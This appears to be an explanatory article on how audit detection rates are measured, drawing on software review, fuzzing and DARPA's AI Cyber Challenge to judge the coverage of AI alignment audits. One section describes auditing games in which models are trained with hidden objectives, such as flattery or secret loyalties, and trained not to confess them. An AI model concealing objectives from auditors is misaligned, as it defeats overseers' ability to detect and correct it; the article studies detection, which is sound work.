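# What software audit detection rates suggest about the coverage of AI audits

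## Detection rates, and why they are hard to measure

In a software security audit, auditors look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to break a program's security. They find some and miss others. In an alignment audit, which is a newer practice, investigators examine an AI model for objectives or behaviours that its developer does not want. Readers of either kind of report have to judge how many flaws were missed, whether the report lists ten or none.

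Software researchers have worked on that question for more than forty years. Alignment auditing is much newer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the science as only just beginning. Using software figures to estimate the coverage of AI audits requires knowing what each figure counts, and out of what total.

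### How people search software

In a code review, people read source code to find faults. The reviewers are usually developers other than the author, and they now mostly read one proposed change at a time. They can examine parts of the program that no outside visitor would trigger. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, recommends code review in its *Testing Guide* for finding flawed business logic, mistakes in access control and deliberately hidden backdoors. But when Braz and Bacchelli asked practitioners what made security hard to judge (*Software Security during Modern Code Review*, 2022), some pointed to third-party libraries, whose code is often unavailable, and to faults that appear only when the program runs. Dangerous interactions between distant parts of a program are also hard to spot when reading line by line. OWASP adds that the code on the live server may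 differ from the code the reviewer read.

Owners hire penetration testers to break into a running system using a real attacker's methods, often without the source code. According to *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would. A successful break-in also shows that the flaw is real. But testers cannot test the whole system, because they have a deadline that a real attacker doesn't, and owners tend to rule out techniques that might bring the system down. Some tests also stop at an agreed level of access, so nobody examines what lies beyond it.

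A failed penetration test therefore proves that something is badly wrong, but if you pass, as Gary McGraw says in a line quoted by OWASP, "you do not know that you don't have a very bad problem". Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a page on a community site for software testers, compares the test to a financial audit. It checks how well an organisation finds its own flaws, but is a poor main method of finding them.

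A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for vulnerabilities they report. The participants include students and people who make a living from bounties, and they usually have access only to the running product, plus the source code if it is public. Over the years, a large crowd can examine obscure parts of a program that a hired team would never have time for. But nobody is responsible for covering the program evenly, and participants look where the pay is good or flaws are easy to find.

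Fuzzers are automated tools that run a program on many generated inputs and save the ones that cause crashes. They are used by developers on their own code and by outside researchers on other people's. The operator doesn't need a theory of what might be wrong. But a fuzzer finds a fault only if one of the inputs reaches it and the fault produces a crash or another signal that the operator has set the fuzzer to detect. For example, a web shop that shows one customer another customer's invoices doesn't crash, so a fuzzer would miss the fault unless it had been set up to check for that. Static analysis tools, the other main type of automated tool for finding faults, scan source code for suspicious constructions without running it.

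### How people search a model

Reading a language model's code reveals little about how the model will behave, because the behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training that nobody can read like a program. So people usually check a model by trying it out. In red-teaming, the developer's staff, outsiders or other AI models probe an AI system with inputs meant to bring out harmful behaviour.

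A hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal when asked, is harder to find, and a model with one may pass ordinary tests of its behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a model that adds chocolate to recipes where it does not belong. A tester can notice the chocolate, but the model's underlying objective was to score well with the reward model, a second AI system that grades answers during training. The model had learned that the reward model gives high marks to chocolate. In an alignment audit, auditors try to identify the objective behind such behaviour. They may talk to the model, search its training data or use interpretability tools, which translate some of its internal computation into terms people can understand.

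What auditors can do depends on their access. Black-box access only lets them query the system, while white-box access lets them inspect its code, weights or training data. The same terms apply to software, where a code reviewer has white-box access and a penetration tester often does not.

Researchers test whether alignment audits work by playing auditing games. One team trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model, and another team, which does not know what it is, tries to find it. In its auditing game, Anthropic calls the team that plants the objective the "red team", although that team does no red-teaming in the usual sense. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate models with planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. In both projects, the researchers had to train the models not to confess, because the models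 otherwise tended to admit what they had learned.

### Flaws found over flaws present

The detection rate of an audit is the share of the flaws present that it finds:

detection rate = flaws found / flaws present

Software researchers often call the detection rate "recall" and write it as TP / (TP + FN), where TP (true positives) is the number of real flaws reported and FN (false negatives) is the number missed.

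Suppose two firms audit different programs, and each reports ten real flaws. The first program had 12 flaws and the second had 200. The first firm missed two flaws and the second missed 190, so their detection rates were 83% and 5%, but a reader couldn't tell this from the number of flaws each reported. A longer list wouldn't imply a high detection rate either. If the second firm had found 40 flaws, it would still have missed 80% of the flaws in its program.

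An empty report is even harder to interpret, because excellent auditors of a clean program and hopeless auditors of a bad one both produce it. Its value as evidence depends on how often such auditors find a flaw when there is one, and on how likely a flaw was in the first place. Suppose half of all models of some kind have a hidden objective, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. A model with an empty report still has a 9% chance of having a hidden objective if the auditors find 90% of them, and a 41% chance if they find 30%.

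The detection rate in that example means something slightly different. A program usually has many flaws, so a single audit has its own detection rate, the share of those flaws it finds. The target model in an auditing game typically has one planted objective or behaviour, which the auditors either identify or do not, so the rate is the share of audits that succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

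Auditors can miss a flaw for two reasons, which *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper on static analysis tools by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes. A tool may have no check for that type of flaw, or its check may fail because the surrounding code is too complicated. Coverage is how much of what could be wrong, across all kinds of flaw, an audit can find, so a missing check is a gap in coverage, and running the tool for longer won't close it. A tool can therefore have a high detection rate on the flaws it can recognise and still miss every flaw of another type.

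It also matters whose rate a figure describes. Take a program with 20 flaws and reviewers who each find six of them, or 30%. If two reviewers find the same six, the pair also has a rate of 30%. If their lists have nothing in common, the pair has 60%. Chance would put them in between. When each reviewer has a probability p of finding any given flaw, whatever the others find, k reviewers together find on average

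1 − (1 − p)^k

of the flaws. With p at 30%, that gives 51% for two reviewers and 83% for five.

The formula overestimates how many flaws several reviewers will find together, because it treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws, and that no reviewer can find the other ten. A single reviewer still finds 30% of the 20 flaws on average, but five reviewers together find just under 50%, and even a hundred could not find more than 50%.

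The combined detection rate covers all searches across all teams, from the first review to the last bounty claim. It is at least as high as the rate of any single search, and it determines how many flaws remain in the program. The claim that audits miss most flaws may be true of one reviewer's afternoon of work but false of all the searches a company runs in a year.

The detection rate ignores false alarms, which are reports of flaws that don't exist, so someone who marks every line of a program as faulty will get a perfect score. For this reason it is usually paired with precision, TP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are correct, where TP (true positives) counts the correct reports and FP (false positives) counts the false alarms. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), which covers a later NIST exercise, explains that precision can also reward indiscriminate flagging.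 If a test contains as many sound places as flawed ones, a tool that flags all of them still gets a precision of 50%. The exercise therefore also measured discrimination, which credits a tool with finding a flaw only if the tool does not flag the repaired version of the same code.

Scoring in auditing games can also be lenient about false alarms. In AuditBench, the agent submits ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any one of them is right. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, but they might matter to a developer who had to investigate all ten.

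### Where the denominator comes from

Counting the real flaws that an audit found is laborious but possible. Determining how many flaws are present is harder. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues describe the ideal test material as a set of large programs, written as they would be in industry, with every defect identified. No such set exists, and creating one would take immense resources. Production software is realistic and large, but nobody knows all its flaws. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities are both real and known, but any one program has too few of them for statistical analysis. Artificial test programs can contain any number of known flaws, but their code does not much resemble production code. Without the ideal test material, researchers can plant flaws, compare independent searches or wait for later discoveries.

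The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant known flaws in a program, let auditors search it, and count how many of the planted flaws they find. The rate can also be used to estimate how many real flaws the program has, a method that Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) credit to Mills in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*. In a simple example from Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding*, testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, a rate of 75%. Suppose they also find 30 real flaws. If real flaws are exactly as hard to find as planted ones, those 30 are 75% of the total, which gives an estimate of 40 real flaws, with ten still to be found.

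This estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. The detection rate comes out too high if they are easier to find and too low if they are harder. If the testers in the example actually found only 50% of the real flaws, they missed 30, not ten. Delaitre, Black and colleagues wanted the planted flaws in their own exercise to sit within the program's existing data flow, show up only on a narrow range of inputs and look like a human programmer's work. They also noted that the quality of planted flaws tends to drop as the planting becomes more automated. Auditing games have the same problem because they also rely on planting, and a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

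One way to estimate a detection rate without altering the program is to have two teams search the same code independently and compare their results. The less their lists of flaws overlap, the more flaws both teams have probably missed. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates the total number of flaws from this overlap. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would if all flaws were equally hard to find. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, warn of this problem, especially when there are few reviewers. A cruder variant uses the number of distinct flaws found across all the searches as the total. This leaves out every flaw that all of them missed, so it overstates each search's detection rate.

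Another way to estimate a detection rate is to wait for users to report the defects that were missed. PPI's *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) describes an industry version of this method, in which developers record every defect they find before release and, after 90 days, add those that customers have reported. If the developers found 90 defects and customers reported ten, the developers' rate is 90%. The count leaves out defects that nobody has reported yet, so the rate starts too high and falls over the years as more are reported. If another 25 defects turn up later, the rate for the same work drops to 72%. Krishnan objects that this measure also ignores how many customers use a product and how long it has been on the market. A program with hardly any users can therefore look very well tested.

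Vulnerabilities can take especially long to discover. Customers will complain if their invoices print wrongly, but they usually won't notice a security hole until somebody goes looking for it. If a criminal finds it, it may never be reported or counted.

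## Flaws planted for human code reviewers

In a handful of experiments since the early 2000s, people have searched between 100 and about 2,000 lines of code for flaws the experimenters already knew about. A single reviewer or pair of reviewers found between an eighth and about four fifths of the flaws, depending on the experiment. The lowest results came from reviewers who had not been told to look for security problems.

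### Bugs and sabotage in voting software

In 2007, expert reviewers found no bugs in Pvote, a 460-line voting-machine program by the computer scientist Ka-Ping Yee. That result alone didn't show how good the reviewers were, so a further test, described in Yee's dissertation, used 100 lines of code with three planted bugs of different difficulty. After about 20 reviewer-hours, several reviewers had found the "easy" bug, one had found the "medium" bug and nobody had found the "hard" one.

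Twenty hours for 100 lines is 12 minutes a line, and hardly any commercial software gets that much attention. Voting machines made by the American company Diebold ran on more than 50,000 lines of code. At that pace, one person would have needed about five years of full-time work to read it all.

As a group, the Pvote reviewers found two of the three planted bugs, though that figure would have been different with easier or harder bugs. The review is more useful as evidence that experts can study a few pages of code at great length and still miss a planted bug. The reviewers found no bugs in the original 460 lines, which was decent evidence that the code had no easy bugs but weak evidence that it had no subtle ones.

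In an earlier exercise of this kind, pairs of students in a graduate security course at Rice University played developers paid to rig an election. They spent two weeks hiding malicious changes in Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting program of about 2,000 lines. Each pair then had a week to audit two programs that other pairs had altered. The rules forbade comparing the altered code with the original, so the auditors had to rely on memory.

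Many of the changes were meant to fool people who tested the program without reading it. One pair's code gave extra votes to a party only on voting terminals numbered above two, in the hope that testers would set up no more than two. Another pair's code did nothing until voters had cast a certain number of ballots. A third accepted any PIN longer than nine digits.

Two pairs of reviewers audited each program. About two thirds of the changes were found by both pairs, and all but one of the rest were found by one pair, so a single pair found between two thirds and five sixths of the changes on average. The change that neither pair found was an extra start-up option that disrupted a terminal's communications.

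In some cases the auditors spotted a change but didn't work out what it did. In one such case, a pair had altered how the program told candidates apart, so that if one candidate's name formed the beginning of another's, one of them would receive the votes of both and the other would vanish from the tally. A mistake in the sabotage may have made it harder to analyse. Still, it is generous to count this as a success in the detection rate, since an election official would need to know that votes were going to the wrong candidate.

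The students had several advantages over real auditors. They knew the original program, its code was clean and well commented, and the rules prohibited drastic rewrites. But they were fitting the audit around their other work.

### Ordinary developers and web code

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application, Anchor CMS, which had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. Some allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in other visitors' browsers. Others allowed cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The rest allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them.

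None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. Those who reported more real ones also tended to report more false ones, so a high score may partly reflect a readiness to flag anything suspicious.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) used a much shorter piece of code and far more reviewers. They recruited 146 people online, most of them software practitioners, to review a proposed change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' holidays. The reviewers thought the study was about code review in general. Each received at random one of two versions of the change, which contained different vulnerabilities.

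In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, which left it open to SQL injection. In the other, employees buying extra days of holiday could enter a negative number, and the system would pay them instead of charging them. Both flaws come from failing to check what users type, and neither takes much security expertise to fix. But SQL injection is a textbook attack that looks much the same wherever it appears, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found it. Only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw.

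Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found. That figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't. The share of reviewers who found it was only about three times as high.

The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without giving its type, and let those who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of 28 reviewers found the SQL injection and seven of 52 found the negative-number flaw, which raised the overall detection rates to 81% and 32%. More than two thirds of the second group therefore missed a flaw in 145 lines of code even after learning that there was one. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that people were taking the task seriously, and eight reviewers said they had mistaken it for the vulnerability.

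The extra finds can't be attributed entirely to the warning, because no group took a second look without one. The reviewers had also just answered questions about security, which might have reminded them what to look for.

### What an instruction changes

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving different groups of reviewers different instructions from the start. All 150 reviewers read the same 160 lines of code, which handled registration for a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' private details to a log file whenever a certain database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

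One group received no special instructions. The researchers told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups got the same information and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, which the researchers had cut down from the 78 in OWASP's code review guide, and the other had only the seven items that applied to this code. The averages below combine the two flaws.

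| Group | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Told to look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% | 54% |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% | 57% |

Adding a sentence or two of instruction raised the average detection rate from 12% to 54%. The paper's headline figure, that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is again an odds ratio. Of the reviewers without instructions, 24% found at least one flaw, compared with 72% of everyone else. The 3% in the table represents one reviewer out of 33, so the true rate for such reviewers could be as high as about 16%, which would still leave a wide gap.

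The reviewers' explanations suggest that the instruction worked by directing their attention to security. Of those who had no instructions and missed the log leak, nine said they were focusing on something other than security. In the group with instructions but no checklist, only one gave that reason. Lack of knowledge was harder to fix. It was the most common explanation for missing MD5 in both groups, and telling people to think about security doesn't teach them that MD5 is broken. The one person who found the log leak without instructions worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake.

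The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items pointing to the two planted flaws. More than half of the reviewers who had a checklist missed the log leak. A few said they had ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Others considered the right question but got the answer wrong, like the reviewer who judged MD5 a good choice.

Hints seem to have less effect than a direct request. In the experiment in *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities before reviewing code. The priming did not significantly change their reviews, and the developers paid attention to security only intermittently throughout.

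The group without instructions is probably the best guide to everyday code review. When Braz and Bacchelli interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, most did not immediately mention security as a focus of their reviews. Commissioned security auditors know they are looking for security flaws, so the instructed groups are a better comparison for them.

### Why the results differ so much

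| Experiment | Code | Reviewers | Known flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-a-Vote, 2004 | About 2,000 lines | Pairs of graduate students, two pairs per program | Malicious changes | Both pairs found about two thirds; one change escaped everyone |
| Pvote, 2007 | 100 lines | Experts, about 20 hours in all | Three planted bugs | Several found the easy one, one found the medium one, nobody found the hard one |
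| Edmundson and colleagues, 2013 | Small web application | 30 hired developers | Seven vulnerabilities | Nobody found all seven |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | About 140 lines | 146 online participants | One per reviewer | 65% and 21% found them; 81% and 32% after a warning |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 160 lines | 150 online participants | Two | 12% on average without instructions, 54% with them |

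The size of the code doesn't explain the pattern in the table. The Rice students had more than ten times as much code to read as the online reviewers, most of whom had years of professional experience, and the students found a larger share of the flaws. But the students also had a week, remembered what the program had looked like before, and knew that somebody had tampered with it. None of these experiments varied only the length of the code, so they can't show how quickly detection falls as programs grow.

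Knowing that a flaw exists helps a reviewer more than being asked to look for one. A reviewer who has found nothing after an hour might reasonably decide that the code is clean and stop, but the Rice students knew that an empty report meant they had failed. Auditors in an auditing game also know that there is something to find. A company examining its own program or model usually doesn't, so results from people who do will tend to overstate how well its auditors would perform.

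Whether the flaw is malicious or accidental also matters. Sabotage often involves adding code that has no good reason to be there, so some of the Rice students began with whatever looked unusual, such as odd uses of the code that handles mouse clicks. An accidental vulnerability is often something missing, like the check for negative numbers in the holiday system, and a reviewer has to think of the line that should be there. This may partly explain why students did so well against sabotage while developers did so badly against a simple oversight. But a capable saboteur could leave out a check on purpose and make it look like an oversight, which would remove the reviewer's advantage.

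*Understanding the How and the Why* (Fulton, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) studied accidental flaws in an undergraduate course where 14 teams wrote programs averaging 2,363 lines and then attacked one another's work for points. The teams often found simple programming mistakes while testing for something else. Flaws that came from misunderstanding a security concept took deeper knowledge and more focused tests to find, and the teams rarely looked for them.

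How much extra reviewers help depends on the flaw. Suppose a company picked reviewers at random from people like those in the 2021 experiment and didn't warn them about security. It would need three for a 95% chance that at least one would find the SQL injection, and 13 for the same chance with the negative-number flaw. For the log leak in the 2022 experiment, it would need five reviewers with instructions and nearly a hundred without. Colleagues who trained in the same place probably miss more of the same flaws than people picked at random, so a real team might need to be larger. According to Braz and colleagues, Edmundson and colleagues had already warned that manual review could be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several people.

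### Did experience help?

Years of experience made little difference. Edmundson and colleagues found that more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. In the 2021 and 2022 experiments, neither years of professional software development nor years of using Java, the language of the code, had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for other factors. People who reviewed code more frequently did better in the first experiment but not the second.

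Thinking about vulnerabilities when writing one's own code was the only habit associated with success in both experiments, though in 2022 the association was significant only for the log leak. Each model tested around twenty factors, so about one would have looked significant by chance even if none mattered. Chance is a less likely explanation for this habit because the association appeared in two separate experiments.

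However, years of programming are a poor measure of security knowledge, which may well matter. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers who had taken security courses, knew about vulnerabilities or kept up with security news were more likely to find the SQL injection, although these factors were not significant in the full model. Before the 2022 experiment, the researchers showed the code to two security engineers, with five and two years of experience in the field, and both found both flaws. But two people are a very small sample, and the researchers had consulted them partly to confirm that the flaws could be found. The experts who reviewed Pvote, by contrast, did not find the hard bug.

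More time seems to have helped reviewers find some flaws. In the 2022 study, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the log leak, and people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither had a significant effect on finding MD5, probably because the name is visible in the code and a reviewer only has to recognise the problem, whereas finding the leak requires tracing what ends up in the log. But finding the leak may also have made reviews longer, because writing up a flaw takes time.

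### From short exercises to large programs

These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers find vulnerabilities in large programs. In both online experiments, all the code appeared on a single page, and reviewers could find the vulnerabilities without looking at other parts of the system. In a large program, the input might arrive in one file and cause damage in another that a different team wrote years earlier. Braz and colleagues caution that their results might not hold for larger changes, or for changes that deal with several issues at once, because these put more strain on the reviewer's memory and attention.

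The choice of flaws also pushes the detection rate up. For the 2022 experiment, the researchers took vulnerabilities from OWASP's list of the most serious web application risks, aiming for ones that a reviewer could discover with the checklist. They ran 13 trials beforehand, partly to see how often people found the flaws. This is sensible, because a flaw that nobody finds can't show whether instructions help. But flaws in real programs aren't selected this way, and hardly any reviewer may be able to find some of them.

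Reviewers in these experiments searched much less code than Diebold's program contained. An employee of SAIC, a contractor that had independently reviewed the program, said that hiding malicious code in it would be "easy" and put the chance that the code would go undetected at 99.9%. That figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, and it is far more pessimistic than the Hack-a-Vote results, which came from a program about one twenty-fifth the size.

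The choice of participants may have had the opposite effect. The online reviewers' only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, they had never seen the code before, and they would not have to live with the consequences of a mistake. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher, such as when developers review their own projects. Students and freelance developers doing a one-off job may also know less about security than a specialist firm's staff. Even so, 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it, and those who dropped out were probably less keen than those who stayed.

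Size probably has the stronger effect. A highly motivated specialist can read 160 lines with great care, but no specialist, however motivated, would have time to spend 12 minutes on each of 50,000 lines.

### Reviewers with AI assistance

All five experiments took place before AI assistants became a normal part of programming. Recent studies look at how people review code with an assistant's help, though not all of them measure how many flaws people find. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, with two versions of a review tool built on a large language model. One presented an AI-written review at the start, and the other let developers ask for help during the review.

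The developers generally preferred to start from the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also worried about false alarms and about how far to trust the tool. Their preference doesn't show that they would find more vulnerabilities this way. A good list of problems could help them find flaws they would otherwise miss, but it might also discourage them from looking for others.

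*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. In 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's account. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it pointed out a weakness to attacks that flood a service with traffic. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

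Two out of 14 is 14%, close to the 12% average for reviewers without instructions in the 2022 experiment. This may be a coincidence, because nobody had planted the flaws and these participants were writing code with an assistant, not reviewing a colleague's. But the second participant's success fits the earlier results, since all 14 could have asked their assistant about security but had to think of it first.

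## Flaws planted for automated tools and AI systems

Automated systems can search far more code than those reviewers did. The largest test of such systems on planted flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems together found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities, but four of them each found fewer than half.

### How the competition worked

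Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to find and fix vulnerabilities for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The scored challenges came from 24 open-source C or Java projects of between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines. Experts made most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on past vulnerabilities. The organisers did this because language models' training data might have included information about published vulnerabilities, according to *SoK*, a systematic analysis of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Just over half of the flaws could be anywhere in a project. The rest were in proposed changes of between 163 and 1,407 lines, which narrowed the area the systems had to search.

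To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, for instance by crashing the program. The organisers could run the input themselves, so false alarms were easy to expose. But this rule limited the competition to flaws that a machine can detect when they are triggered, so the negative-number flaw in the holiday system would not have qualified. The organisers also left five challenges out of the scoring because those challenges had no harness, a small program that feeds inputs to part of a project.

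### Counting the planted flaws

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Andrew Carney said the teams had found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later cut the total to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues also count 63, which makes the detection rate 86%. The teams patched 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80% of the 54 they found, though DARPA's article gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that they patched.

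In the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel. Together, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15. Carney's slides give a total of 59 planted vulnerabilities, so the detection rate was 37%. Some of the rise to 86% in the final must reflect better systems and better language models. But the organisers also chose new projects and flaws, and switched to a standard set-up that took teams less work to support, so the rise doesn't measure progress on the same test.

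### One system compared with seven

| Team | Flaws proved | Share of 63, at most | Spending on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 68% | $29,400 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 65% | $1,100 |
| Theori | 34 | 54% | $11,500 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 44% | $21,100 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 44% | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 44% | $2,900 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2% | $600 |

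The counts in the table follow from the number of submissions and the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for each team. Trail of Bits (2025) also reports 28 for its own system. The percentages are upper limits because some of the flaws the teams found may not have been planted. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could also score by finding real vulnerabilities in the same code.

A company that used one of these systems, chosen at random, would have found fewer than half of the planted flaws on average. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and missed nine. If they had missed flaws independently of one another, they would have missed only about one, so some flaws were hard for all of them.

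Teams that spent more on language models did not consistently find more flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug found the second-most flaws with a system built around fuzzing and conventional program analysis. It used language models mostly to write starting inputs for the fuzzer.

### What a fuzzer finds alone

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted flaw. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. This test was easier than the competition because the researchers had already picked the right harnesses and the fuzzer didn't have to manage dozens of projects at once.

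| | C | Java | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzer alone | 30 (75%) | 4 (17%) | 34 (54%) |
| Seven systems together | 36–38 (90–95%) | 16–18 (70–78%) | 54 (86%) |

The fuzzer did badly on Java partly because the Java programs required structured inputs, such as XML files, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle both poorly.

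The competing systems found eight C flaws and 14 Java flaws that the fuzzer missed. Combined with DARPA's total of 54, these counts give the ranges in the last row of the table. DARPA described the teams' success rates in the two languages as similar, but they differed by more than ten percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues credit the extra finds largely to language models, which could work out from the source code what a valid input looked like. Some flaws could be triggered only by a PDF containing a particular kind of form. Of the 22 extra finds, 15 were in the challenges that pointed the systems to a recent change, so the models did best when they had little code to search.

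Both the fuzzer and the competitors missed seven flaws. Two were in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and could be triggered only by input that made it through several steps of scrambling or encryption. Others were in PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files, where one flaw made the program hang so often that the fuzzer never got past it to find others. The systems also tended to discard separate hangs as duplicates because the hangs left nearly identical traces.

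### Systems that broke down

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how many of the misses came from breakdowns, but the logs were too incomplete to show whether a system had failed to recognise a flaw or had stopped working. They still conclude that system stability explains most of the difference in the teams' scores.

Trail of Bits and Theori were doing well but stopped scoring at about the time their systems received Wireshark, a network analysis program that took up around a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and by the end its system had submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. Team Atlanta's winning system did no work on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, although it kept sending signals that it was running. POI had seven planted flaws, so this failure accounts for up to a third of the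 planted flaws that Team Atlanta missed.

Smaller errors also made teams miss flaws that the fuzzer could find. One bug in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input only once discarded correct answers. Team Atlanta nearly lost its ability to patch anything because one line of code made its system skip files with "fuzz" in their path. The organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of projects, which the team noticed a few hours before the deadline.

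These failures should count against a system's detection rate, because a breakdown leaves a customer's flaws unfound just as a weak search does.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues now list 25 in ten projects.

By the seeding method described earlier, if the systems found 86% of the real flaws, as they did of the planted ones, the projects had 29 real flaws and only four remain. That is hard to believe of the 54 million lines of code that DARPA says the systems analysed. The security company AISLE, whose AI analyser has been searching open-source code since at least 2025, is credited with finding more than 280 recorded vulnerabilities in 78 projects, including curl. The planted flaws were probably much easier to find than the real ones that remain.

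Some of the planted flaws were deliberately easy. According to the organisers' notes, the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and a networking tool called shadowsocks-libev were there to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. These three projects held 21 of the 63 flaws. The five in shadowsocks-libev were the same mistake repeated in one large function. A few planted backdoors contained the word "flag", as in hacking competitions, and the fix was just to delete them.

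Other planted flaws were probably harder to find than most natural ones. In curl, the organisers hid a flaw behind a layer of encryption, which rarely happens when a programmer forgets a check. Hard flaws like this lower the detection rate and easy ones raise it, and there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

The planted and unplanted flaws also differed in type. The planted Java flaws included command injection, which lets an attacker make the program run commands of their choice, and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. At least ten of the 15 unplanted Java flaws made a program run out of memory or of space for nested function calls. The projects may have had few unplanted injection flaws left, or the systems may have been worse at finding unplanted ones, but the competition results don't show which.

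### Tests on real vulnerabilities

Researchers can avoid artificial flaws by testing tools on code that later turned out to be vulnerable. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested five free static analysis tools on 815 past code changes that had contributed to 319 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The researchers wanted to test the tools on changes as a reviewer would have seen them, whereas earlier studies had mostly tested finished releases. One of the best-known earlier studies, by Lipp and colleagues in 2022, used partly artificial material.

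The best tool, Flawfinder, gave a warning somewhere in a vulnerable file for 89% of the changes, but in a vulnerable function for 52%. At least one of the five tools gave a warning in a vulnerable function for 78% of the changes.

Even 78% is an overestimate, because any warning in the vulnerable function counted as a detection, whatever it was about. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions had nothing to do with the vulnerability. A reviewer who investigated one of these might have noticed the real flaw nearby, or might have dismissed the warning without finding the flaw.

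Many of the misses came from rules that were too narrow. For example, one tool's rule for insecure connections looked for functions from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, but the vulnerable code used Windows functions.

Language models don't depend on such fixed rules. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test from AISLE, used 95 real vulnerabilities that the company's own analyser had found. A deliberately simple analyser, running on small or inexpensive models, found up to 65 (68%) of them again. The scoring was much stricter than in the static analysis study, because a report counted only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack conditions and consequences.

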